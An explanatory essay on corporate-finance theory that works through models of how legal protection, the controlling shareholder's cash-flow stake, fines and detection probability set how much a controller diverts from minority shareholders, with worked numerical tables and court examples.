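# How the cost of diversion sets how much controlling shareholders take

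## What is diversion, and why does it cost the controller anything?

A controlling shareholder is an owner with enough votes to decide what a company does. Diversion is what he takes out of the company's profit for himself before the rest goes to all the shareholders as dividends. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) reports that most public companies in Western and Eastern Europe, Asia and Latin America have a controlling shareholder, who is typically also a top manager. Other people still buy shares in these companies, so they must expect him to leave them something. Economists explain his restraint by self-interest. They assume he weighs each further dollar of diversion against what it costs him. Much of what the theory predicts about share prices, ownership and investor protection follows from assumptions about how that cost behaves.

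Suppose a company that makes machine parts earns $1 million a year. Its founder holds shares with extra votes, so he has 60 percent of the votes but a right to only 40 percent of whatever the company pays out. The votes give him control, and the 40 percent is his cash-flow stake, α (alpha). The outside, or minority, shareholders get the remaining 1 − α, or 60 percent, of the dividends but cannot outvote him. Pyramids produce the same kind of gap, as La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002) point out in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*. An owner with 51 percent of a holding company that owns 51 percent of a firm controls both but receives only about 26 percent of the firm's dividends.

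The founder can divert profit by having the firm sell parts too cheaply to a second company that he owns outright (transfer pricing), by borrowing from the firm on easy terms, by paying himself an inflated salary, or by buying the firm's assets for less than they are worth. *Minority Blocks and Takeover Premia* (Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi, 2005) notes that the power and social standing a controller may enjoy take nothing away from the other shareholders, so they don't count as diversion.

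Much diversion is legal, even in rich countries with working courts. Johnson and colleagues describe an Italian machinery maker, Marcilli, owned 51 percent by a Swiss firm, Sarcem, and 49 percent by two other investors. The two investors alleged that Sarcem made Marcilli export only through Sarcem, took too large a markup on the resale, overcharged it for trade fairs and paid it late. The court declined to appoint an investigator, reasoning that Sarcem's influence fitted a policy for the group as a whole. In a French case, the Peronnet family controlled one company and set up another that only family members owned. The second company borrowed money, built a warehouse, leased it to the first and repaid the loan out of the rent. The judges found a legitimate business purpose and did not consider whether the rent was fair. Johnson and colleagues think British and American courts would have been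 much more suspicious. They chose cases that legal scholars regard as typical of how courts in these countries reason, so the cases show what the law allowed, but they are little evidence of how often it happened.

### What the controller pays

If the founder diverts $100 of profit to himself, he gains at most $60, because he would have received the other $40 through his shares anyway. The gain comes from the outside shareholders. Losing the $40 on his shares discourages him from diverting profit, and so does the cost of diversion itself, c(k,s), where s is the share of profit he diverts and k measures how costly the law makes diversion.

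La Porta and colleagues represent the cost of diversion with a single function and mention intermediary companies and legal risks as examples of what it includes. One function is enough for their purposes, but it combines at least four different costs, and a more skilful controller would not reduce them all equally.

The controller may have to hide the transfer. That means false or confusing accounts, a nominee to hold the second company, and care about who else learns of it. La Porta and colleagues suggest that the need for secrecy is one reason controllers avoid sharing control. Hiding a transfer is mostly skilled labour, so greater capability would reduce this cost of diversion most directly. But some controllers don't need to hide the transfer. The minority investors in Marcilli had sat on its board and could list each overcharge, but this didn't help them.

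The controller also faces an expected legal penalty, which is roughly the probability p that someone discovers the diversion and a court punishes it, multiplied by the size of the punishment. Gary Becker's economics of crime is based on the same calculation. With a one-in-ten chance of a $500,000 penalty, the founder should count $50,000 as a cost. Greater capability could lower p, but it does much less to reduce the penalty once a court has ruled. A clever controller may also find a legal way to divert. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2000), in *Investor protection and corporate governance*, write that "sufficiently imaginative insiders" can often get around the precise statutory rules of civil-law countries. NBER's *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* concerns a similar case, in which controllers obey the rules on disclosure and approval but make deals that may still benefit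 them at other investors' expense. Ingenuity should help controllers less in common-law countries, where judges can condemn a scheme as unfair even if no statute describes it.

The transaction itself can waste money. La Porta and colleagues argue in the 2000 paper that with no investor protection, insiders could steal profits "perfectly efficiently". As protection improves, they have to use clumsier methods, such as channelling profits through intermediary companies. Where protection is very good, they can do little more than overpay themselves, hire relatives and undertake some wasteful projects. A relative who runs a division badly may cost the firm far more than the founder gains by employing him. Skill at concealment could reduce this waste indirectly, because the founder uses the roundabout method only to avoid being caught making a plain transfer. If he could hide the plain transfer,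 he would have no reason to use the more wasteful method.

Finally, money that leaves the firm stops earning there. If $100 would have grown to $120 inside the company but grows to only $105 in the founder's own account, diversion has destroyed $15. Better concealment does not reduce this loss. Better management might even increase it by raising the firm's returns, although a skilled founder might also find better investments outside. There is some indirect evidence that the difference between inside and outside returns matters. Friedman, Johnson and colleagues (1999) found that measures of corporate governance explained the falls in currencies and stock markets during the Asian crisis of 1997–98 better than standard macroeconomic measures did. They suggest this may be because managers expropriate more when economic prospects worsen and governance is weak. Managers would do so if the profits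 they give up by looting had been holding them back, but other mechanisms would produce the same pattern. A controller can also avoid losing any growth by waiting until the profits are in and taking his share just before the dividend, which is the timing in the 2002 model of La Porta and colleagues.

So greater capability plausibly makes diversion less costly to hide and less likely to be punished, which would also reduce some of the waste. It has no clear effect on the forgone return.

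### From perquisites to deadweight loss

The idea that a part-owner takes too much because he bears only part of the cost goes back to Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Their owner-manager spends company money on things he enjoys at work, such as a nicer office, thicker carpets, or a bigger computer than the job needs. A sole owner bears the full cost of these perquisites. Once he has sold 5 percent of the shares, a dollar of perquisites costs him 95 cents, so he spends until the last dollar gives him only as much satisfaction as 95 cents of his own money would. In general, if he owns a fraction α of the shares, a dollar of perquisites costs him α dollars. Jensen and Meckling assume the outside shares carry no votes, so he keeps full control however little he owns.

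They also worked out who bears the loss. Suppose the machine-parts company would be worth $10 million under a sole owner, but buyers foresee that once the founder has sold them 60 percent, he will spend enough on himself to reduce its value to $9 million. They will pay 60 percent of $9 million, which is $5.4 million. Together with his remaining $3.6 million stake, the founder has $9 million. He bears the whole $1 million loss, offset only by his enjoyment of the perquisites. The proof assumes that buyers forecast his behaviour correctly on average, and it applies at the moment of sale. After the sale, 60 cents of every further dollar he takes comes from the buyers. He would gain from being able to promise restraint beforehand, but he has an incentive to break that promise later.

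This owner-manager doesn't spend everything on perquisites because Jensen and Meckling assume that each additional one is worth less to him than the one before, and that he cannot turn them into cash at a constant price. In a footnote, they exclude the manager who can steal cash "with constant returns to scale", for whom the terms of trade would depend only on the "fence commission", the cut that a dealer in stolen goods takes.

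This footnote is important for diversion because a controller who takes money has no such reason to tire of it. Suppose the fence keeps 20 cents of every dollar the founder takes. The founder receives 80 cents, gives up 40 cents in dividends, and comes out 40 cents ahead. The same is true of every further dollar, so he takes all of the profit. If the fence keeps 70 cents, the founder loses 10 cents on each dollar and takes nothing. When the marginal cost (the cost of diverting one more dollar) is constant, he takes everything or nothing, unless something like a legal cap limits him. For a controller to choose to take only some of the profit, each additional dollar must cost more to divert than the last.

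Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1998), in *Why Higher Takeover Premia Protect Minority Shareholders*, built that into a model of takeovers. A bidder gains control of a company that has no large owner and can raise its value by an amount v. He then chooses the share s of v to divert. All shareholders together are left with (1 − s)v, while he privately receives d(s)v, which is less than the firm gave up. The difference, s − d(s), is a deadweight loss: value that nobody receives. It plays the part of the cost c(s), with the law held fixed. His payoff, apart from the fixed expense of the bid, is

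α(1 − s)v + [s − c(s)]v.

Diverting another dollar brings the controller that dollar, minus α in lost dividends and the marginal cost c′(s). He stops when c′(s) = 1 − α. For the founder, that is when diverting another dollar would waste 60 cents of it.

A rising marginal cost doesn't guarantee that such a point exists. If it climbed from zero to 30 cents and no further, the founder would still take everything. Burkart and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the first dollar costs nothing to extract and the last is wasted entirely. They don't derive these conditions from anything about companies or courts. Still, there are reasons to expect the marginal cost to rise. A sensible controller uses his cheapest method first, so later dollars have to go through more expensive ones. Courts may also become less tolerant as the firm empties. In a Belgian case that Johnson and colleagues report,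 the court did not object in principle to a subsidiary supporting its parent as long as the subsidiary was not in danger of bankruptcy, though it barred further transfers without judicial review. But a single method may work at any scale. A controller who sets the price at which the firm sells its whole output can move a large part of the profit about as easily as a small one.

In a takeover, each small shareholder holds out for what a share will be worth afterward, so the bidder makes no profit on the shares he buys. If he held no shares beforehand, he gains only what he diverts. A larger stake would make him divert less, so he offers just enough to attract half the votes, and the firm ends up with the controller who has the least reason to limit diversion. A rival bid that forces him to pay more also makes him buy more shares, which protects the shareholders who kept theirs.

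The same paper contains a small example of what happens when a bidder is better at extraction. Burkart and colleagues use it to show that a rule forcing bidders to buy larger stakes can backfire, by driving away the clumsy bidders and leaving the efficient one. They give the clumsy bidder a cost of s²/2 and the efficient one a cost of sᴷ/K, where K is a whole number above 2. The larger K is, the longer the marginal cost stays near zero before it shoots up at the end. With the founder's 40 percent stake and $1 million of profit, the stopping rule gives these figures:

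| Cost function | Founder diverts | Wasted in the process | Left for outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| s²/2 | $600,000 | $180,000 | $240,000 |
| s¹⁰/10 | $945,000 | $57,000 | $33,000 |
| s¹⁰⁰/100 | $995,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |

In every row, the founder has the same stake and the same desire for money, the marginal cost of diversion rises, and diverting the last dollar wastes all of it. In the bottom row, though, the cost becomes significant too late to help the outside shareholders.

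## How does the controller's own stake limit how much is taken?

In that table, the founder's stake stayed at 40 percent and only the cost function changed. La Porta and colleagues (2002) used a general cost function and worked out how diversion changes with the controller's stake and with the law.

A firm has an amount of cash, I, and puts it into a project with a gross return R, so an R of 1.2 turns each dollar into $1.20. Its profit is RI. One shareholder controls the firm completely. When the profit comes in, he diverts a share s of it and pays out the rest as dividends, which gives him

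α(1 − s)RI + sRI − c(k,s)RI.

The first term is his part of the dividends, the second is what he diverts, and the third is what the diversion costs him. Every term contains RI, so dividing by it doesn't change which s is best for him. That leaves

U = α(1 − s) + s − c(k,s).

The division is harmless only because the cost of diversion grows in proportion to profit. A controller whose firm is ten times as large pays ten times as much to divert the same share. This assumption is reasonable for transactions that waste part of the money passing through them, but less so for a fixed fine. A $500,000 fine might stop the founder of the machine-parts company from diverting anything, but it would hardly deter someone who controls a firm earning $1 billion.

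The stopping rule is the one from the takeover model, with the law now included and the marginal cost written as cₛ:

cₛ(k,s) = 1 − α.

A sole owner (α = 1) takes nothing, because diversion would cost him something and gain him nothing. A controller with all the votes but no claim on dividends (α = 0) keeps diverting money until diverting another dollar would waste all of it.

### Four assumptions about the cost

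La Porta and colleagues make four assumptions about c. Diverting a given share costs more where the law protects investors better (cₖ > 0). The cost rises with the share diverted (cₛ > 0), and each additional dollar costs more to divert than the one before (cₛₛ > 0). Better protection also raises the cost of diverting each additional dollar (cₖₛ > 0), an assumption they call crucial.

Making diversion more costly doesn't always reduce how much a controller takes. Suppose a new law requires any company that trades with its controller's relatives to file a report, and the report costs $20,000 to prepare. The controller pays $20,000 whether he diverts $100,000 or $400,000, so once he has decided to divert, the law has no effect on how much he takes. A law that makes judges examine large transfers more closely than small ones would reduce the amount, because it raises the cost of diverting each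 additional dollar.

The predictions follow from asking what must happen for the stopping rule to hold again after something changes. Suppose k rises a little while the controller's stake stays the same. The marginal cost at his old choice of s is now above 1 − α, so he has to take less until it comes back down. The stricter law raises marginal cost by cₖₛ per unit of k, and taking less lowers it by cₛₛ per unit of s, so

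ds/dk = −cₖₛ/cₛₛ.

Both terms in the fraction are positive by assumption, so better protection means less diversion. If his stake rises instead, the right-hand side of the stopping rule falls, and

ds/dα = −1/cₛₛ.

A larger stake therefore also means less diversion, and how much less depends on how steeply marginal cost rises. If it rises slowly, a small increase in the stake reduces diversion a lot. If it rises sharply at some point, as in the bottom row of the earlier table, the controller stops near that point almost regardless of his stake.

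### The four predictions

La Porta and colleagues use these results to make predictions about Tobin's q, the market value of a firm divided by the cost or book value of its assets. In the model, q = (1 − s)R, which is the value of the firm to an outside shareholder who receives only dividends. They predict that q is higher when the country has better investor protection (H1), the controller has a larger cash-flow stake (H2), or the firm has better investment opportunities (H3).

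We learn little about diversion from testing H3. The controller's choice of s doesn't depend on R in this model, so q rises with R simply because better projects are worth more. A model without diversion would give the same prediction. H1 and H2 do test the theory, and a later section covers the results.

Their fourth prediction, H4, is that a larger stake raises q by less where investor protection is good. It sounds obvious, since a controller whom the law already restrains has less need of restraint from his own shares. But the four assumptions don't imply it. The effect of the stake on diversion is −1/cₛₛ, so H4 depends on how the steepness of the marginal cost changes as k rises. A higher k can change the steepness directly, and it also makes the controller stop at a lower s, where the steepness may be different. The assumptions say nothing about either change. La Porta and colleagues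 get H4 by choosing a particular cost function,

c(k,s) = ½ks².

The marginal cost is then ks, a straight line through zero whose slope is k everywhere. Setting ks equal to 1 − α gives

s = (1 − α)/k.

The table works this out for two stakes and two levels of protection. The last column assumes R = 1.2.

| Protection (k) | Stake (α) | Share diverted (s) | Share wasted (c) | Tobin's q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
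| 2 | 0.3 | 0.350 | 0.123 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 1.05 |

Raising the stake from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts diversion by 10 percentage points when k is 2 and by 5 points when k is 4. The gains in q are 0.12 and 0.06, respectively, as H4 predicts. The larger stake cuts diversion by two-sevenths in both cases, so H4 holds here because there is less diversion to cut when protection is good.

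With k = 2, the founder with a 40 percent stake and $1 million of profit diverts $300,000 and wastes $90,000 of it. The firm pays the remaining $700,000 in dividends, of which the outside shareholders get $420,000 instead of the $600,000 they were due. The founder ends up with $490,000, compared with $400,000 if he had diverted nothing. The outsiders therefore lose $180,000, of which he gains half and the other half is wasted. With this cost function, the split is even for any values of α and k. Tobin's q excludes the whole $300,000, including the $210,000 that reached the founder, because it measures the firm's value to outsiders.

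The stake and the law can also substitute for each other. The founder's diversion would halve if a legislature doubled k from 2 to 4, or if he raised his stake from 40 to 70 percent.

A different cost function that also meets all four assumptions can reverse H4. Suppose the marginal cost is ks/(1 − s), which starts at zero and grows without limit as the share diverted approaches 100 percent. The controller then diverts (1 − α)/(k + 1 − α). With k = 0.1, raising his stake from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts diversion from 87.5 percent to 83.3 percent. With k = 0.5, the same increase cuts it from 58.3 percent to 50 percent, so better protection has doubled the effect of the stake. Where the law is so weak that he takes nearly everything, more shares don't change much. This also happens in the quadratic version once k falls below 1 − α. The formula then gives an s above 1, meaning that he takes all the profit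 and a slightly larger stake makes no difference. So if H4 failed in the data, that would be stronger evidence against the quadratic cost function than against the idea that stakes restrain controllers.

### Taking the money before the firm invests it

In this model the founder takes the same share of profit in good years and bad. *Corporate governance in the Asian financial crisis* (Johnson, Boone and colleagues, 2000), the published version of the 1997–98 crisis study mentioned above, gets a different result by assuming the theft happens earlier. *Propping and Tunneling* (Friedman, Johnson and Mitton, 2003) restates the solution and builds on it.

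The firm starts with retained earnings I. The founder takes an amount S, in dollars rather than as a share, and the firm invests what is left at the gross return R. The theft costs him S²/2m, where m stands for how easy theft is, so a high m means weak protection. His payoff is

αR(I − S) + S − S²/(2m).

A dollar that he leaves in the firm grows to R dollars, and αR of that belongs to him. A dollar that he takes is worth a dollar minus the marginal cost, S/m. He stops when the two are equal, which gives

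S = m(1 − αR).

With retained earnings of 100, m = 50 and a 40 percent stake, the controller takes 26 when the return R is 1.2 and 38 when it is 0.6. He takes more at the lower return because a dollar left in the firm is worth 24 cents to him instead of 48.

Outside shareholders who count on the controller's stake to protect them get less protection when the firm's prospects are worse. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts theft by 12 when R is 1.2 but only by 6 when R is 0.6.

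The damage from the extra theft depends on how easy theft is. In the next table, the stake stays at 40 percent and retained earnings stay at 100, while R falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

| Ease of theft (m) | Theft, before and after | Outsiders receive, before and after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13, then 19 | 62.6, then 29.2 | 53% |
| 50 | 26, then 38 | 53.3, then 22.3 | 58% |
| 100 | 52, then 76 | 34.6, then 8.6 | 75% |

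Without any theft, the outsiders' receipts would fall by 50 percent, because the return has halved. Extra theft adds 3 percentage points to that fall in the first row and 25 in the last. It could explain why share prices fell so much further in some countries than in others, but only if theft was very easy in the countries where they fell furthest. *Privatization and Corporate Governance* (Johnson and Shleifer, 2004) describes how the effect could spread to a whole economy. When investors lose confidence and expected returns fall, managers steal more, less foreign capital comes in, more domestic capital tries to leave, and both share prices and the currency drop.

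If R recovers to 1.2, outsiders' receipts quadruple in the last row but only a little more than double in the first, so the firms with the weakest protection should recover most. Bae, Baek and colleagues (2012), in *Do controlling shareholders' expropriation incentives imply a link between corporate governance and firm value?*, model both the crisis and the recovery. Lemmon and Lins (2003), in *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, And Firm Value*, likewise treat the crisis as having worsened firms' investment opportunities, which made expropriation more tempting.

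At R = 0.6, the project in the example loses 40 cents on the dollar, and everyone would be better off if the firm returned the cash to its shareholders. The model doesn't allow this. The founder invests whatever he doesn't steal, so some of what he steals would otherwise have been lost in a bad investment, although none of it goes to the other shareholders.

### Which timing is right?

The two models differ mainly in when the controller can access the money, although they seem to disagree about whether R matters. Their cost functions are the same apart from scale. With retained earnings of 100, m = 50 corresponds to k = 2, and at R = 1 the founder takes 30 percent in both models.

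Friedman and colleagues assume that the controller can't take the proceeds of an investment, at least until the next period. Investors never learn the return, but they can get a reasonable idea of the firm's revenue by counting its customers or measuring its output. The assumption makes sense for a cement works, but less sense for a trading company whose controller sets the prices at which it sells to his own affiliates, because he can take the profit as it arrives.

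If the founder could take the money either early or after the profit came in, at the same cost, his choice would depend on the return, R. At R = 1.2, waiting for the profit gains him 10.8, after the cost of diversion and his lost dividends, while taking the money early gains him 6.8. At R = 0.6, waiting gains him 5.4 and taking it early gains him 14.4. The choice switches at R = 1, where money left in the firm neither grows nor shrinks. So the model of La Porta and colleagues plausibly describes a controller in ordinary times, and the version with early theft describes one who expects the business to shrink.

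### What the controller would lose next year

Neither model includes a future period. Friedman and colleagues add one, along with a debt payment D that the firm must make each period. If the firm can't pay, it closes, and the founder loses his continuation value, which is everything he expected to gain from keeping the firm going. This loss is the only penalty for default, because courts in their model are too weak to let creditors seize anything.

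Suppose the same firm, with retained earnings of 100, m = 50 and a founder who holds 40 percent, owes 40. When R is 1.2, the founder takes 26 as before, and the firm can easily pay. When R is 0.6, taking the 38 he would take without the debt would leave 62 to invest, which would return only 37.2. He can either take 33.3, which leaves just enough for the firm to pay its debt, or let the firm default and take 50. After the cost of theft, the first is worth 22.2 to him and the second is worth 25, so he takes 33.3 if his continuation value is more than about 2.8.

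At R = 0.4 the firm can pay its debt only if the controller takes nothing, which he will do only if his continuation value exceeds 25. At R = 0.3 he would have to put in 33 of his own money, which Friedman and colleagues call propping and treat as negative theft. If moving money in costs as much as moving it out, he would do this only if his continuation value exceeded about 69. Otherwise he loots the firm. Debt therefore leads him to take less after a moderate shock and more after a severe one.

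The controller's stake has almost nothing to do with this restraint. When the firm can only just pay its debt, there are no dividends to share, so his 40 percent stake gives him no incentive to take less. He holds back to protect future profits, including those he expects to steal.

Friedman and colleagues give examples of controllers rescuing firms and of controllers looting them. In 1999 Lee Kun Hee, the chairman of Samsung Electronics, donated part of his own wealth to pay off the debts of Samsung Motors, a subsidiary close to bankruptcy. After Russia devalued the rouble in August 1998, most of the banks and firms that collapsed were completely looted, and creditors and minority shareholders got nothing. These examples don't show that controllers decided by comparing continuation values, since an owner might also rescue a subsidiary because his creditors or his government press him to.

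Johnson and Shleifer doubt that a controller also behaves well to protect his reputation with investors. If a manager treats shareholders well while the economy is growing fast, they learn little about how he will treat them in a slump. In Johnson and Shleifer's view, he could easily take from shareholders for several years and still raise new money afterwards. If they are right, his continuation value is smaller than it looks, because looting doesn't permanently prevent him from raising money.

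### One controller with a fixed stake

La Porta and colleagues assume that a single shareholder runs the firm. They defend this with the secrecy argument from the last section and by noting that an owner who gives up control invites bids from raiders who want to expropriate minority shareholders themselves.

When two people share control, the amount taken depends on whether they cooperate. Suppose two partners hold 20 percent each, and each can divert through his own companies at k = 2. If they act as one owner with 40 percent, they take 30 percent of the profit through each set of companies, or 60 percent in all. If each acts alone, he ignores the loss on his partner's shares and takes 40 percent, for a total of 80 percent. A partner might instead watch the other, which would make diversion costlier. The model doesn't predict which of these will happen, so it is most reliable for firms with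 one large owner. Of the 539 firms that La Porta and colleagues studied, 422 had only one shareholder with more than 10 percent.

La Porta and colleagues also take the controller's stake, α, as given by the firm's history. In practice founders choose how much to sell, which a later section covers. La Porta and colleagues report that all four predictions still hold in a model by Shleifer and Wolfenzon, where the founder chooses both his stake and the size of the firm.

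More troublingly, the founder could keep his shares but shed the risk by signing a contract with a bank that pays him when the share price falls. If the contract covers half of his 40 percent, he bears the loss on only 20 percent, and at k = 2 he diverts 40 percent of the profit instead of 30. The α in the stopping rule is the part of the loss that he actually bears, and outsiders may not be able to see it, because the share register would still list him as a 40 percent owner. However, since he can push the price down himself, the bank would charge him for that risk or refuse the contract.

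Changing α can also change the controller's power. The derivation of H2 raises his stake and holds everything else fixed, but in practice more shares usually bring more votes. On average, the controllers in the sample had 39 percent of the votes and 29 percent of the cash-flow rights, and in the United States they had 21 and 20. Unlike a majority holder, someone with 21 percent of the votes may have to persuade other shareholders. Suppose that raising his stake from 0.3 to 0.5 frees him from this opposition, and that this has the same effect as lowering k from 4 to 2. According to the quadratic table, his diversion then rises from 17.5 percent to 25 percent. La Porta and colleagues accept that this could hide part of the effect of incentives in their data, because the votes and the cash-flow stakes are so close together.

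### Motives other than money

In this payoff, the founder values a dollar of dividends and a dollar of diverted profit equally and cares about nothing else. The amount he diverts depends heavily on this assumption. With k = 2, he diverts 30 percent of the profit. If he cares about the outside shareholders' income half as much as his own, the stopping rule becomes cₛ = ½(1 − α), and he diverts 15 percent. If he wants the company to support his football club, and each dollar it spends on the club is worth $1.30 to him, the rule becomes cₛ = 1.3 − α, and he diverts 45 percent.

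In both cases, a larger stake still makes the controller take less. But his stake has no effect if he puts no value on dividends, perhaps because he wants the company's money for a political cause and has no use for income. He then diverts until the marginal cost reaches 1, which at k = 2 means half the profit, whether he owns 5 percent of the shares or 95. Fines would deter him only if paying them left less for the cause. H2 therefore depends on the controller wanting money from his shares, which is a fair assumption about most founding families but isn't true of every shareholder.

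### Who pays for the diversion

La Porta and colleagues assume that the controller bears the whole cost of diversion himself, and say that their main results don't depend on this. The assumption seems right for a prison sentence or a personal fine, but wrong for many other costs, because the company often pays the lawyers, accountants and intermediary firms. Outside shareholders then bear most of the cost of diverting money from them.

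If the firm pays, the controller receives α(1 − s − c) + s. He bears only a fraction α of the cost, so he stops when αcₛ = 1 − α, or

cₛ = (1 − α)/α.

For the founder, the marginal cost at which he stops rises from 0.6 to 1.5. He will waste $1.50 of the company's money to get one more dollar for himself, because only 60 cents of it is his. With k = 4 and $1 million of profit, the difference is large:

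| | Founder pays the cost | Firm pays the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted | $150,000 | $375,000 |
| Wasted | $45,000 | $281,000 |
| Left for outside shareholders | $510,000 | $206,000 |

In the quadratic case, H1 and H2 still hold, so better protection and a larger stake both raise q. H1 may fail with other cost functions, because a stricter law now affects the outsiders in two ways. It discourages diversion, but it also makes any remaining diversion more expensive, and the outsiders pay 60 percent of that expense. If the founder barely responds to the stricter law, the outsiders can end up worse off.

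## What do legal penalties add when the controller can pay to avoid detection?

In the model of La Porta and colleagues, a higher k might mean bigger fines, stricter judges or more careful auditors, and the founder responds the same way to each. But skill at hiding diversion mainly lowers the chance of getting caught, so to work out what that skill is worth to the founder, we need to separate that chance from the size of the fine.

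### Becker's account of deterrence

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as an ordinary choice, which a person makes if he expects more from it than from the best other use of his time and money. A court convicts him with probability p and imposes a punishment equivalent to losing f in money. Otherwise he keeps the proceeds. On this view, criminals can have the same basic motives as other people, but they stand to gain or lose different amounts from crime.

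If the offender is indifferent to risk, only the product pf, the probability of conviction times the fine, matters to him. A 50 percent chance of a $20,000 fine deters him as much as a 1 percent chance of a $1 million fine. But the first policy costs the public far more, because convicting half of all offenders takes many more police, judges and juries, while a fine of any size only moves money from the offender to everyone else. Becker concluded that the cheapest way to deter such offenders is to lower p almost to zero and raise f to compensate. He thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals so harshly and caught so few of them.

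He also gave reasons why the policy might fail. Judges commonly believe that offenders respond more to the certainty of conviction than to the severity of punishment, and the estimates he cites for seven American felonies are mostly consistent with this. In his theory, this means that offenders like risk, so a small chance of ruin deters them less than a larger chance of a moderate loss. If so, the best policy has a probability of conviction well above zero. Juries may also refuse to convict if they think the punishment is savage.

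### How the chance of getting caught changes what he takes

The founder of the machine-parts company has to decide how much to take as well as whether to take anything. Shleifer and Wolfenzon (2002), in *Investor protection and equity markets*, adapted Becker's calculation to this choice. Their founder diverts a share s of the firm's revenue. With probability 1 − p he gets away with it. With probability p the authorities catch him, he returns the money to the firm, and the firm pays out all its revenue as dividends. He also pays the authorities a fine of f(s) for each dollar of revenue. Per dollar of revenue, he expects

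p[α − f(s)] + (1 − p)[α(1 − s) + s].

He stops diverting when

p·f′(s) = (1 − p)(1 − α).

The left side is the extra fine the controller expects to pay for diverting one more dollar. The right side is his expected gain, the part of that dollar that would have gone to outside shareholders multiplied by the chance that he keeps it.

Suppose the founder has a 50 percent stake in a firm with $1 million of revenue, so the outside shareholders are due $500,000. If the fine is f = 4s², taking a tenth of the revenue would carry a fine of $40,000, and taking half would carry a fine of $1 million.

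| Chance of getting caught | Founder diverts | Fine if caught | Outsiders expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $62,500 | $15,600 | $484,000 |
| 25% | $187,500 | $140,600 | $430,000 |
| 10% | $562,500 | $1,265,600 | $247,000 |

So the founder takes about 6 percent of revenue when p is 0.5 and about 56 percent when it is 0.1. Diversion rises ninefold although the chance of getting caught falls only fivefold, because he pays the fine less often and also keeps the money more often. The first effect alone would raise his take from 6.25 percent to 31.25 percent. The second multiplies that by 1.8, since his chance of keeping the money rises from 50 percent to 90 percent.

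Dividing both sides of the stopping rule by 1 − p gives

[p/(1 − p)]·f′(s) = 1 − α.

This is the earlier rule, cₛ = 1 − α, where the marginal cost is the chance of getting caught, p, times the marginal fine. With this fine, k in the quadratic model equals 8p/(1 − p), so a k of 2 corresponds to a 20 percent chance of getting caught and a k of 4 to a one-in-three chance. If the chance falls below about 6 percent, the founder takes everything.

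The fine is essential because if a court only makes the founder give the money back, he ends up with the same dividends as if he had been honest and loses nothing by trying. Without a fine, he would divert everything even if he had a 99 percent chance of getting caught. Civil suits that can only win repayment for minority shareholders are therefore weak deterrents, unless the suit itself is expensive for him or hurts his reputation.

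The founder could also put the money where a court can't recover it. Langlais (2007), in *Too much or not enough crimes?*, studies offenders who protect their gains in case they are arrested, and calls this dissembling. If the founder could keep the diverted money after getting caught but still had to pay the fine, his stopping rule would become p·f′(s) = 1 − α. At p = 0.5 he would take 12.5 percent of revenue, twice as much as before. At p = 0.1 he would take 62.5 percent instead of 56, a much smaller proportional increase, because he seldom had to return the money anyway.

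Shleifer and Wolfenzon give every firm in a country the same p to keep the model simple. They mention that p might be higher in regulated industries, or in firms where a second large shareholder watches the first. They also let the founder choose how many shares to sell, which the next section covers.

### Why not a ruinous fine?

If the founder has only a 10 percent chance of getting caught (p = 0.1), the legislature could multiply the fine. Raising it from f = 4s² to f = 400s² cuts his take from 56 percent of revenue to about 0.6 percent. An enormous fine for any diversion at all would stop him.

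Shleifer and Wolfenzon call this the "boil them in oil" result and choose their assumptions to exclude it. They assume that the fine on the first cent is practically zero, that the marginal fine rises with the amount diverted, and that this rise doesn't steepen too fast. The last assumption also leads to H4, the prediction that the controller's stake matters less where investor protection is good. The cost function that reversed H4 in the last section violates this assumption once the controller takes more than half the profit.

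They exclude ruinous fines for practical reasons. Very heavy civil penalties are rare in most countries because people think them unfair, defendants have limited wealth, courts sometimes convict the innocent, and a powerful defendant who faces an exorbitant fine may corrupt the court. Their assumptions about the fine's shape would still hold if the fine were multiplied by 100, so the exclusion depends on these practical reasons.

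The limit on wealth is probably the most important of them. Under f = 400s², the fine for taking everything is $400 million. Suppose the founder has $2 million besides his shares. If he takes all the revenue, he has a 90 percent chance of keeping $1 million and a 10 percent chance of losing his dividends and his $2 million. On average he comes out with $700,000, compared with $500,000 if he is honest, so he takes everything in spite of the fine. The fine would deter him only if he had at least $4 million to lose, or $49 million if his chance of getting caught were 1 percent. The threat of prison can deter someone who has no more money to lose, but, as Becker points out, prison also costs the public money, and a court can take only so many years from him.

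If a small theft already carries the maximum fine, the fine also gives the founder no reason to stop there. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006), a law-review article on cover-ups, cites George Stigler's argument that offenders will choose serious offences if every offence carries the same maximum fine. A founder who faces ruin for taking 10 percent of the revenue risks little further punishment by taking the rest.

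### Paying to avoid detection

So far the founder has had no influence over p, the chance that he gets caught. Shleifer and Wolfenzon note that their results still hold if p depends on how much he takes, but in their model he can't spend money to reduce it. Sanchirico finds this omission in almost all of the economics of law enforcement, which treats detection as something the state does and the offender makes no effort to avoid.

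One of the few exceptions Sanchirico found was Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*. In Sanchirico's example, an offender facing a $100,000 fine would pay up to $1,000 to reduce his chance of getting caught by one percentage point. If the fine doubles, he would pay up to $2,000 for the same reduction. Becker left out this extra spending on hiding when he assumed that raising a fine costs almost nothing. Malik concluded that the best fine isn't necessarily the highest possible one.

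Sanchirico gives examples of what hiding evidence costs companies. Many have a "document retention policy" meant partly to destroy documents, and someone has to enforce it. The chip maker Rambus allegedly held an annual "shred day", when it gave employees burlap sacks and, at least once, pizza, beer and champagne. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen cut costs in 2000 by dismissing some of the people who handled its shredding. By June 2001, the accountants who worked on Enron had piles of paper that they should already have destroyed under the firm's policy. Andersen then shredded much of it in a hurry, and a jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jury instructions were too broad.

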